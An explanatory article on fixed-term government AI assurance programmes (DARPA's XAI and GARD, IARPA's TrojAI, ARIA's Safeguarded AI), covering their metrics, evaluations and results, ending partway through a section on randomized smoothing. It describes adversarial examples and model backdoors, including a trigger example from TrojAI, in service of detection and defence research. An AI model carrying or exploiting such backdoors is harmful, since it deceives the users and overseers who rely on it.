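# Fixed-term government research programmes on AI assurance: stated goals and end results

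## What is a fixed-term AI assurance programme, and how is it run?

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system will behave safely, securely and as specified. Since the mid-2010s, several governments have funded it through research programmes with an end date. An agency hires an official to design the programme and pick teams from universities and companies. The teams work for a few years until the funding ends, and whatever they have built then needs another organisation to support it if it is to continue.

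Three agencies have run most of these programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, is part of the US defence department. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the US intelligence agencies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is much younger. *How UK's new innovation agency works*, an article on the news site Science Business, lists it among several national agencies modelled at least partly on DARPA. Germany and France instead funded consortia of companies and research institutes.

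What counts as evidence varies a good deal between programmes. For DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), it was a change in the user. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) wanted people who depend on a system's decisions to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" it. For IARPA's TrojAI programme, the evidence was the probability that a given model contains a backdoor, and for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, it is mathematical guarantees.

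### Some technical terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. The alteration may be noise too faint for people to see, or something as visible as a sticker on a street sign. It exploits a weakness that nobody put in the model on purpose.

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited proposals for IARPA's programme, gives a simple example. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labels each one "speed limit sign", and can later make a self-driving car drive past a real stop sign by putting a sticky note on it. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing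 is unlikely to expose the trojan.

A learning-enabled component is a part of a machine whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, such as the neural network that interprets camera images in a driverless vehicle. The rest of the machine may be conventional software, which engineers have long known how to check, but their usual methods do not work on the learned part.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by software, that a system meets a written specification. *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) describes the use of such methods in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme. In 2017, a professional team of attackers, already inside one partition of a helicopter's mission computer, tried to break out and disrupt the aircraft in flight, and failed. However, the proof covers only what the specification states, and nobody has a complete written specification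 of what a pedestrian looks like.

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind, and they were still at an early stage when several of these programmes began. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the same month that DARPA invited proposals for its programme on adversarial examples.

### From pitch to transition

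A programme starts with one person's idea. Fisher, who was a programme manager at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and is now ARIA's chief executive, describes the process at DARPA. A new manager first answers the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions proposed by a DARPA director of the 1970s. The first question is "What are you trying to do?", which must be answered without jargon. Later questions cover the limits of current practice, the risks, the cost and the time needed, and the last is about the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions.

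If they agree, the manager writes a public solicitation, which the American agencies call a Broad Agency Announcement. It divides the work into technical areas (TAs), numbered parts with their own goals and teams. Government experts help the manager judge the proposals. A former DARPA official recalls in *The DARPA Model* that the agency received five to ten times as many proposals as it could fund. The teams chosen to do the research are called performers.

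The work then runs in phases separated by gates, where the agency decides whether to continue, change or stop a team or a whole part of the programme. To inform those decisions, the agency may pay a test-and-evaluation team, separate from the performers, to measure what the performers' systems do. The strictest arrangement uses sequestered data, which is test data that the performers never see. In TrojAI's original design, performers submitted their detection software, and the testers ran it on their own machines against a hidden set of AI models. The software had 24 hours to check the whole set, which in the first stage contained 100 models, allowing about 15 minutes for each.

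The last stage is transition, the handover of the products to a body that will use or maintain them, which is generally not the research agency itself. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity* (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies), IARPA "does not deploy technologies directly to the field" and expects its customers in those agencies to take over the results. DARPA sometimes follows a promising programme with a successor, a pattern that *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* calls "multigenerational". Otherwise, managers and support staff typically move on and may no longer be available to answer questions about their work, as DARPA warns in *Our Research*, the introduction to an archive of finished programmes.

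Managers' terms are also short. In 2021 Fisher said the maximum at DARPA was six years; DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* now gives two years, with a possible extension to four. DARPA puts the average programme at three to five years, and a new manager first needs time to win approval and choose teams. So the official who sets a programme's goals is often not the one who reports its results. Fisher left HACMS halfway through. Jeff Alstott managed TrojAI when it invited proposals in 2019, and Kristopher Reese managed it when the final report came out in 2026. Safeguarded AI has also changed directors midway.

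### One solicitation in detail

An agency writes down a programme's goals, metrics and gates in its solicitation. DARPA published the solicitation for its programme on adversarial examples, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (HR001119S0026), on 12 February 2019 and gave teams until 11 April to propose. It stated three objectives: a sound theory of defensible AI, general defence algorithms, and a framework for testing defences in realistic scenarios. Because DARPA wanted general defences, it excluded work aimed solely at stopping specific attacks.

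The work fell into two technical areas. TA1 covered theory (TA1.1) and defences (TA1.2), and TA2 covered the testbed, the software for testing those defences. DARPA barred any organisation selected for TA1 from TA2, so that nobody would build the software used to test their own work. A separate Government Evaluator, not recruited through this solicitation, would devise the scenarios and run the tests.

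DARPA defined success with two ratios. Take four accuracy figures for the same model: N with no attack, P under attack with no defence, B under attack with an existing "baseline" defence, and M under attack with the new defence. Then

Defence Figure of Merit (DFOM) = (M − P) / (N − P)

Defence Improvement over Baseline Defence (DIBD) = (M − P) / (B − P)

The first, DFOM, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, so a perfect defence scores 1. The second, DIBD, is the accuracy the new defence recovers divided by the accuracy the old one recovers. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time when it is not attacked, 10% under attack with no defence, 30% with the old defence and 40% with the new one. Its DFOM is 30/80, or 0.375, and its DIBD is 30/20, or 1.5. Those scores would pass the first phase, where DARPA wanted more than 0.3 and 1.3, but fail the second phase.

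The targets then rose steeply. For images, DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.7 and a DIBD above 2 in the second phase, and above 0.95 and 3 in the third. For sound and video, the DFOM targets were the same, but the DIBD had to exceed 10 in the second phase and 100 in the third. Even a defence that restores all the lost accuracy, which has a DFOM of 1, can have a DIBD above 100 only if the baseline defence restores less than 1% of the loss. That may have seemed plausible in 2019, when DARPA knew of no published defence against physical attacks on audio systems, but it meant that a team could miss the target because the existing defence was decent. DARPA also wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples, which could mean success on nine samples in ten or on only one in ten.

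DARPA planned 48 months in three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, with a main evaluation towards the end of each. It reserved the right to fund proposals in increments, with options for continued work at the end of one or more phases. In practice, this clause serves as the gate between phases. DARPA said that it would consider whether a team met its target alongside the type of attack, the amount of computation used and further measures, some of which the teams could suggest. A manager could therefore defend continuing to fund a team that missed its target, or dropping one that met it with an excessive amount of computation.

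TrojAI's plan was closer to a mechanical rule. The testers would score each detector with the log score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. The penalty is 0 for certainty in the right answer and grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty. If half of the test models contained trojans, a detector that guessed by always giving a 50% probability would score 0.693. The goal for each stage was half the guessing score, here 0.347, and the next, harder stage could begin once the performers had reached it. Funding for the second year still depended on "satisfactory performance" and on the budget, which left the sponsor a good deal of discretion.

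### How the agencies and their ways of paying differ

The other two models are based on DARPA's. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes DARPA as a flat organisation that gives trust and autonomy to managers with limited tenure. A programme's designer largely decides how much independent testing it gets.

IARPA also uses short terms but puts more weight on measurement. Its *A Day in the Life of a PM* lists developing "rigorous test and evaluation criteria" as part of a programme manager's job. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said a quarter of the budget goes to testing, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). In Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, he put testing at about $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified programme, which implies a total budget of about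 $10 million a year. TrojAI drew its testers from four institutions, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In IARPA's podcast episode *Disbelief to Doubt*, a speaker describes a customer who takes a technology because it is better than what the customer has, even though the programme has not met its metrics.

ARIA uses different terms and exercises less control. Its managers are called Programme Directors and its performers Creators. ARIA requires quarterly progress updates, works to agreed milestones and treats a failed experiment as "a learning or pivot". It also keeps no rights to the intellectual property, as ARIA's *How we work* sets out, and generally does not ask Creators to match its funding. This approach suits research that nobody can plan fully in advance, but it makes results harder to compare with the plan later. In Safeguarded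 AI, the comparison is harder still because ARIA renumbered the technical areas in May 2026, and TA2 now refers to applications, which used to be TA3.

The Army Research Office distinguishes three funding instruments. The government uses a procurement contract to buy goods or services for its own benefit, and a grant to support a public purpose while staying largely out of the work. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the government takes a substantial part in the work. For GARD, DARPA also allowed "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements that resemble commercial deals. All of these pay teams to do research, whether or not it succeeds.

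In a prize competition, the organiser publishes a task and a scoring rule, entrants build what they like, and the highest scorers win the money. DARPA chose this form for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems (software that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human help). The rounds serve as phase gates, and the organiser must define success before the final, whereas a research contract can leave that vague for years. But entrants build for the scoring rule, so any fault in the rule affects the results.

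### The programmes at a glance

The XAI dates and team budgets in the table come from Gunning's 2016 plans. The £59 million for Safeguarded AI comes from ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The TrojAI dates come from the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

| Programme | Agency or country | Dates | Budget, where public | Goal | Public end record |
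|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 (plan) | 8–12 teams at $0.8m–2m a year each (plan) | AI that users can understand and appropriately trust | Retrospective |
| GARD | DARPA | 48 months from December 2019 (plan) | No award level set in advance | General defences against deceptive inputs | Press statement |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Announced 2017 | – | Safety assurance for machines with learning-enabled components | Performers' papers and software |
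| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | 2023–2025 | About $30m in prizes | Automatic discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities | Competition database |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Began 2020, extended 2022 | – | Detection, later also removal, of hidden backdoors | Final report (2026) |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Until end of 2027 (plan) | £59m | Mathematical guarantees for AI-produced code, controls and models | Restructuring notices so far |
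| KI-Absicherung | Germany | 2019–2022 | About €41m | A safety case for AI that detects pedestrians | Project publications |
| Confiance.ai | France | 2021–2024 | About €45m | Methods and tools for trustworthy AI in industry | Project publications and tools |

### Judging an end result

The documents in the last column are not equally strong evidence, since they range from a press statement to a final report of several hundred pages. The sponsor or the people it paid usually wrote them. Four questions help in reading them.

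The solicitation is the best source for what the agency promised, because the agency wrote it before anyone knew the results. It may contain more than one promise. GARD's numerical targets and its aim of general defences are separate promises, since a defence could meet the targets on a handful of attacks without being general.

Unlike a log score, "appropriate trust" is not a quantity, so Gunning proposed assessing it through users' ratings of an explanation, their ability to predict what the system would do, and their performance on the task. These measures can give conflicting results, since a user may find an explanation perfectly clear and then make worse decisions with it.

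Who measures the results can differ within a single programme. XAI's developers were to demonstrate their systems on problems they chose themselves in the first phase, and on common problems set by an outside evaluator in the second. The team that modelled the psychology of explanation was to validate its own model because the government evaluator would not assess it.

A programme's goal can change while it runs. TrojAI began as a two-year effort to detect trojans. In 2022, according to Reese and colleagues, IARPA extended it to cover more kinds of AI and to remove trojans as well as detect them. ARIA has redirected Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity, citing the pace of AI progress. A new goal may be a sensible response to a changed field or a way to avoid reporting on the old one. To judge which, we need to know when the goal changed, what the tests had shown by then, and whether anyone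 still reported against the original target.

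## Did DARPA's Explainable AI programme help users understand and trust AI?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from May 2017 to 2021, and the evidence that it helped users is mixed. A programme team at Oregon State University found in a series of studies that explanations helped people describe how a game-playing system made its choices, but those people's predictions of its next move stayed erratic. Other researchers have since found that explanations improve people's decisions on some tasks and make no difference or do harm on others.

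### What DARPA asked for

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's web page for the programme, XAI would create machine-learning techniques that make models more explainable while keeping their predictions accurate. The techniques also had to help users trust AI systems appropriately, which was Gunning's aim.

The word "appropriately" makes this much harder. A user with appropriate trust follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and reverses the rest, will be correct on 62. If explanations persuade the user to accept 90% of each, that rises to 74. The user now trusts the system more and makes better decisions, but catches only 2 of its 20 errors instead of 6, and would get 80 right by accepting every answer.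 So an increase in trust or in correct decisions does not by itself show that trust has become more appropriate.

In his 2016 solicitation, Gunning divided the work into two technical areas (TAs). Teams in TA1 would build explainable learning systems, each with a model and an interface for presenting its explanations. The TA2 team would summarise what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work. DARPA chose 11 teams for TA1 and one, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), for TA2 (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

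DARPA chose two kinds of problem that matter to the military. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst decides which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews how an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone, behaved on past missions and decides which future missions to give it. Five teams worked on analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. The analyst judges one recommendation at a time, while the operator judges the system as a whole, so an explanation that suits one may be of little use to the other.

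Gunning and Aha list five measures of how effective an explanation is:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria for a good explanation |
| Satisfaction | How complete, useful and accurate the user finds it |
| Mental model | How well the user understands the system and can predict its behaviour in new situations |
| Task performance | How well the user does the job that the system supports |
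| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the system and when not to |

IHMC's psychologists linked these measures in sequence. A good explanation should satisfy users and improve their mental model of the system, which should help them do the task better and trust the system appropriately. Gunning's 2016 plan also offered "extra credit" for correctability, the user's ability to find and fix the system's mistakes, though he thought this was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

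For the first formal evaluations, in autumn 2018, the government's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, gave the teams a template with four conditions. People would use the explainable system with its explanations, without them, and with only some of them, as well as a state-of-the-art system that could not give explanations. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations add, and comparing the explainable system with the state-of-the-art one shows whether making it explainable reduced its accuracy.

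Parts of the plan loosened over time. In 2016, Gunning called the 30-month second phase "Comparative Evaluations" and planned for the evaluator to set common problems. By 2019, Gunning and Aha called it "Government Evaluations" and said the developers and the evaluator had selected the problems. If teams work on different problems, it is hard to tell whether one team's better result comes from a better explanation or an easier task.

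The psychology team's task also changed, from a computational model of explanation in the 2016 schedule to a theoretical one in the 2019 schedule. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, team member Clancey lists his contributions to the programme, which are largely literature reviews, principles of explanation and recommendations for testing AI systems with people. These may be useful to researchers, but DARPA had asked for predictive software.

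The milestones in XAI's solicitation were demonstrations, evaluations and deliveries, with no target scores. So we cannot check XAI against numerical targets, as we can with GARD, and have to look at what happened when people used the explanations.

### How the explanations worked

DARPA wanted a range of methods for future developers to choose from. Some explain a neural network after training, while others build the model from parts that people can understand.

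One team, at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, built a system that answers questions about images. According to Gunning's programme update of November 2017, its methods included gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), which produces a heat map that colours the areas of an image that most influenced a network's answer.

An image network turns a picture into a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids with high values wherever the network detects a particular pattern. Grad-CAM takes the network's score for one answer, say "bicycle", and calculates how much that score would change if the values in each feature map rose slightly. The average change over the grid is the map's weight. The heat in each cell of the grid is then

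heat = max(0, weight 1 × value in map 1 + weight 2 × value in map 2 + …)

Suppose one map responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.6, and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell over the front wheel, where the wheel map has a value of 5 and the grass map has a value of 1, the heat is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. In a cell over the lawn, where the values are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. It then stretches the grid over the picture, highlighting the wheel.

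The user now knows where the evidence was, but not whether the network had detected a wheel or just a round shape. Raytheon BBN's team therefore also matched units inside the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then produce a sentence explaining that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

**Interpretable model structures.** A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used and-or graphs, which describe a scene by its parts. An "and" node lists parts that belong together, and an "or" node lists alternatives. DARPA gives the example of a video of two trucks loading cargo. A graph for "loading" might require a truck and a person carrying a box, and the truck might appear from the side or from behind. The system goes through the video, picks an alternative at each "or" node and records what it found and its level of confidence.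 A user who doubts the answer can ask about it and see, for instance, that the system had very little confidence in its detection of the person.

This record is part of how the system reaches its answer, so it is likely to be more faithful than an explanation produced afterwards. But UCLA's graphs relied on neural networks to pick out features in the images. The graph shows the user that the system labelled something as a truck, but it does not explain why.

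The company Charles River Analytics explained an existing pedestrian detector by experimenting on it. Its software looks inside the network for concepts that a user would recognise, includes or removes them, and records how the output changes. If removing "legs" made the detector miss most pedestrians, for example, the software could report that the detector depends on legs. It uses many such experiments to build a causal model of the network, which it turns into a narrative for the user. This does not change the network, but the causal model is an approximation and can be wrong about cases that the experiments did not cover.

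**Explanations of an agent's choices.** In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It usually reduces each possible action to a single number, its estimate of the total future reward. Oregon State's team split that number by type of reward:

value of an action = predicted reward of type 1 + predicted reward of type 2 + …

The team tried this in a simple strategy game where the agent controls a tank and must choose which of four surrounding quadrants to attack. For example, the agent might expect attacking the first quadrant to bring 80 points for destroying enemies and −50 for damage to the tank, a total of 30. For the second, it might expect 60 and −10, a total of 50, so it attacks the second. The totals show only that the agent preferred this option, but separate bars for each type of reward show that it accepted fewer points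 for destroying enemies in order to avoid damage.

### What happened when people used them

Oregon State's team tested its reward bars with 124 people who were not trained in AI (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*). One group saw no explanations, one saw the reward bars, one saw saliency maps (heat maps of what the agent was attending to), and one saw both. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent before seeing the decision and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

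People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw none. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the full paper on the experiment, reports F(1, 59) = 8.369 and p = .005 for this comparison. This F value implies that the explanations account for about 12% of the variation in scores (8.369 / (8.369 + 59)).

All participants who saw the reward bars, taken together, differed significantly from all those who did not. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (F(1, 122) = 3.001, p = .0858), and seeing the maps accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

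The prediction results were less encouraging. Reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but every group predicted some decisions well and others badly, and the researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice. If people had understood how the agent worked, we would expect their predictions to improve as they saw more explanations. They may have learned enough to describe the agent better without being able to apply that knowledge to a new situation.

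Saliency maps can be hard to read. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people watched clips of an agent playing Pac-Man and judged whether a saliency map matched each clip. Their accuracy rose with practice, from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, where chance was 50%. People who are still learning to read saliency maps are unlikely to gain much from them.

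Dodge and colleagues then asked whether the agent itself was part of the problem. Their first agent was "model-free", so it had learned which actions work well without learning to predict what would happen next. Perhaps users could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no model of the game. The team then built a "model-based" agent, which predicts how the game will unfold and searches through possible moves before choosing one. It played a new game based on StarCraft II, and users could look through a tree of the possible futures it had searched.

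Twenty-two students took part, 11 with each type of agent. In the model-based group, the researchers counted 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the model-free group. Ten of the 11 students in the model-based group made at least one such remark, as did five of the 11 in the model-free group.

These numbers are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. The tree gave people more to talk about, since the model-free display showed only one level of it. Remarks counted even if they were incorrect, and the category for bug reports included remarks that the explanation was confusing. The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between ten out of 11 and five out of 11. Dodge and colleagues described the study as qualitative and its results as encouraging, which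 seems fair.

The clearest result came from changing what users did with the explanations. The team adapted the After-Action Review, a procedure the US Army developed in the 1970s. Before each decision they review, users write down what they think should happen. They then watch what happens, use the explanation to work out why, and note what they have learned. In a controlled study, people with experience of strategy games looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure.

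Participants who followed the procedure made fewer false reports and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw. Since both groups had the same explanations, the difference came from the procedure. The Oregon State team suspects that predicting the agent's action first keeps users from passively accepting it, but did not test that step separately. Adding an explanation to a screen without such a procedure may therefore help users much less.

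All of these users were playing or watching games, but DARPA had intelligence analysts and military operators in mind. Some teams aimed closer to those users, such as the research company PARC, which planned to test its drone explanations with drone operators and analysts. Gunning and Aha also write that initial studies by SRI International, whose system answers questions about images and video, showed a substantial improvement in users' performance, but they give no figures.

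### The programme's retrospective

The official account of the programme is *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues aimed to reflect on "what succeeded, what failed, and what was learned". They knew the programme well but were not independent of it. Gunning had designed it, and Matt Turek, another author, was its project lead at DARPA by 2022. Eric Vorm worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which had evaluated the teams. The journal accepted the article three weeks after submission, following one round of minor revisions.

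In 2016, the goal was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems. In 2021, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the goal had been to enable users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" them, leaving out "appropriately". This may just be shorthand, but the omission is unfortunate because a programme can raise trust by making its systems look convincing, even when people should trust them less.

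*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a later survey, found that users' trust was more strongly associated with how accurate they believed a system to be (β = 0.492) than with how well they felt they understood it (β = 0.388). The survey relied on self-reports collected at one point in time, so it cannot show what causes trust. Still, it suggests that higher trust is poor evidence that an explanation has worked.

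The agencies' web pages are little help in judging the outcome. DARPA's programme page still describes the first full evaluations as "expected in November 2018". The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a synopsis from the year after the programme ended, repeats the original aims but gives no results.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

XAI's plan assumed that more accurate models are usually less explainable. In 2016, Gunning wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a graph. The graph showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable type of model, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. It was "notional", meaning that it showed what DARPA expected rather than measured results. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote a little more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension.

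The programme's own methods suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability does not always hold. Grad-CAM, for example, produces a heat map without changing the network, so the network stays just as accurate. However, the heat map may misrepresent what the network did. The graph does not show this risk, although an unfaithful explanation could be worse for a user than none.

Oregon State's model-based agent has a design similar to that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, so the design can hardly be one that sacrifices performance for explanation. The agent's search tree is a complete record of how it reached each decision, but the tree is far too big for anyone to read. The difficulty was making this explanation short enough to use, and the researchers went through several versions before settling on a display that shows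 only some of the possible actions.

There is also some support for the trade-off. Carnegie Mellon University's team expected model-free agents to perform better eventually, but a model-based agent's plans are easier to show to a user, so the team tried to combine the advantages of both. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to explainability would require comparing the best explainable system with the best unexplainable one on the same task, as the evaluator's template required. Oregon State's studies cannot answer this question because they measured how well people understood the agents, not how well the agents played.

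### What later studies found

XAI's teams worked mainly with the image models and game-playing agents of the late 2010s, and whether their methods carried over to language models is a separate question. Their findings about users are also several years old, and researchers have since run much larger experiments, some with results favourable to explanations.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 checks for product defects. Some used a "black-box" AI, which gave no reasons, and others used an explainable one. The median error rate was five times lower with the explainable AI. Because the workers were doing their own jobs, the result is more relevant to DARPA's aims than a study of students playing a game.

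Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, also found a benefit. They asked 4,302 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI help, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved their performance. However, in a task with only two answers, people can do better by agreeing more often with a system that is usually right, so higher accuracy alone would not show that they had become better at spotting its mistakes.

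Reviews of the wider literature are less favourable. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability with an average sample of 285 people. In several, explanations increased trust and reliance, especially when heat maps accompanied a complex visual task. In others, they made the task more mentally demanding, slowed people down or failed to increase trust. Offering several types of explanation at once was particularly likely to overload people, although in Oregon State's first experiment, people who saw both types did best.

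Another review, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describes research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. This is the opposite of what DARPA wanted. The review also cites a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some circumstances, and notes that the effect depends on how much the user knows about the subject.

The results may conflict partly because some explanations contain nothing useful to the people reading them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments and estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation, given what people already know without it. If that gain is close to zero, a better screen design won't help. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions in a task where they had to detect deception. When people judged whether a text was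 positive or negative, the explanations added very little to what they could work out themselves, and their decisions barely improved.

This makes sense because most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so they learn nothing new from seeing the word "terrible" highlighted. They are much worse at detecting lies. An average over many experiments may therefore not be very informative, since it depends on how many of the tasks people needed help with.

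A defender of XAI could reply that this supports the programme's approach. Gunning wrote in 2016 that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was "a research challenge in its own right", and the programme required its developers to test their explanations on people. Oregon State's team changed its approach twice because of problems those tests revealed. The programme would have missed these problems if it had judged explanations by how sensible they looked to engineers.

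A defender of the programme could add that many later experiments test whether a person makes a better decision on one case after seeing one explanation, which is narrower than what DARPA wanted. The operator in XAI's autonomy problem needs to know which missions a system can handle, and may be unable to overrule it once it is flying. Finding flaws in advance therefore matters more here than the joint accuracy of person and system, and Oregon State's team got its best result in finding flaws.

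Users' expertise may also affect whether explanations help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. When users had some knowledge of the subject, showing them how much each factor contributed to the model's prediction improved their understanding and helped them trust the model appropriately. DARPA's analysts and operators would have such knowledge, unlike most online volunteers.

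I think these replies are good reasons to have run the programme, but they do not show that it reached its goal. Oregon State's best result required a structured procedure as well as an explanation, and the factory study tested somebody else's system. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests a simple precaution. Anyone building such a system now could first test people without explanations, see what they get wrong, and then choose explanations that supply the missing information.

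## Did DARPA's GARD programme produce general defences against deceptive inputs?

DARPA set numerical targets for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which it had not done for XAI. It does not appear to have published a final evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the teams met those targets. Other evidence suggests that defences improved while GARD ran, and that people from the programme worked on some of the best. None of these defences is general. When an attacker can make small changes to the images, the strongest classifiers on public benchmarks still misclassify about 13% to 55% of them, depending on the benchmark.

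### How much "guaranteeing" promised

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hava Siegelmann, the first programme manager, said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". Existing defences stopped the attacks their designers had in mind but failed against others. Siegelmann wanted defences that worked more like the immune system, which defeats an attack and remembers it.

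DARPA took a gloomier view in the solicitation six days later, describing the field as "increasingly pessimistic" and noting recent theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks may be inevitable. It still wanted defences against a very wide range of attacks, including digital noise, stickers on real objects and corrupted training data, whether the attacker knew everything about the system or almost nothing. Every team building defences had to protect still images and also either sound or video, and each phase would include at least one test in the physical world.

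The targets were much weaker than a guarantee. A defence for images could pass the last phase by recovering just over 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack, so some attacks could still succeed. A guarantee would also have to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but DARPA would test only against attacks published before or during the programme, and it told the teams not to develop new ones.

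### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Researchers usually judge a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly even when an attacker may change each image within a fixed limit. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The usual limit there lets the attacker raise or lower every number by up to 8, which people barely notice. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255. An image x with the correct label y counts as a success only if

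model(x + δ) = y for every change δ that moves no number by more than ε

A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so nobody can try every change. Testers instead run attack programs that search for a harmful change, but one may still exist if the search fails. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower it.

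Small changes can fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model rescales the 3,072 numbers to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. Random noise that moves every number up or down by 8/255 typically shifts the score by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that none cancel out, which shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Neural networks are more complicated, but the same effect helps to explain why they are easy to fool.

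Adversarial training is one of the most successful defences. Developers generate adversarial examples at each step of training and train the model on those instead of the original images, as *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains. Mathematically, this is a min-max problem:

choose the model's parameters to minimise the average, over all training images, of [the maximum error on x + δ, over all changes δ within the limit]

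To approximate the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, the training software alters an image in several small steps to increase the model's error. It then works on the outer minimum, the defender's problem, by adjusting the parameters to reduce the error on the altered image. With ten attack steps per image, training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual.

DARPA suggested a well-known version of adversarial training as the baseline that GARD's teams had to beat. It valued the method for working against any attack that stays within the limit, but noted that other kinds of attack still succeed. For example, a model trained to withstand faint noise across a whole picture has not been trained on a sticker that completely changes a few pixels.

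### A guarantee from random noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing gives a proof that a model is robust. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, cite the work of Cohen and colleagues (2019) on this method as an example of a provable guarantee.

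Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change smaller than the certified radius R can alter the system's answer, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

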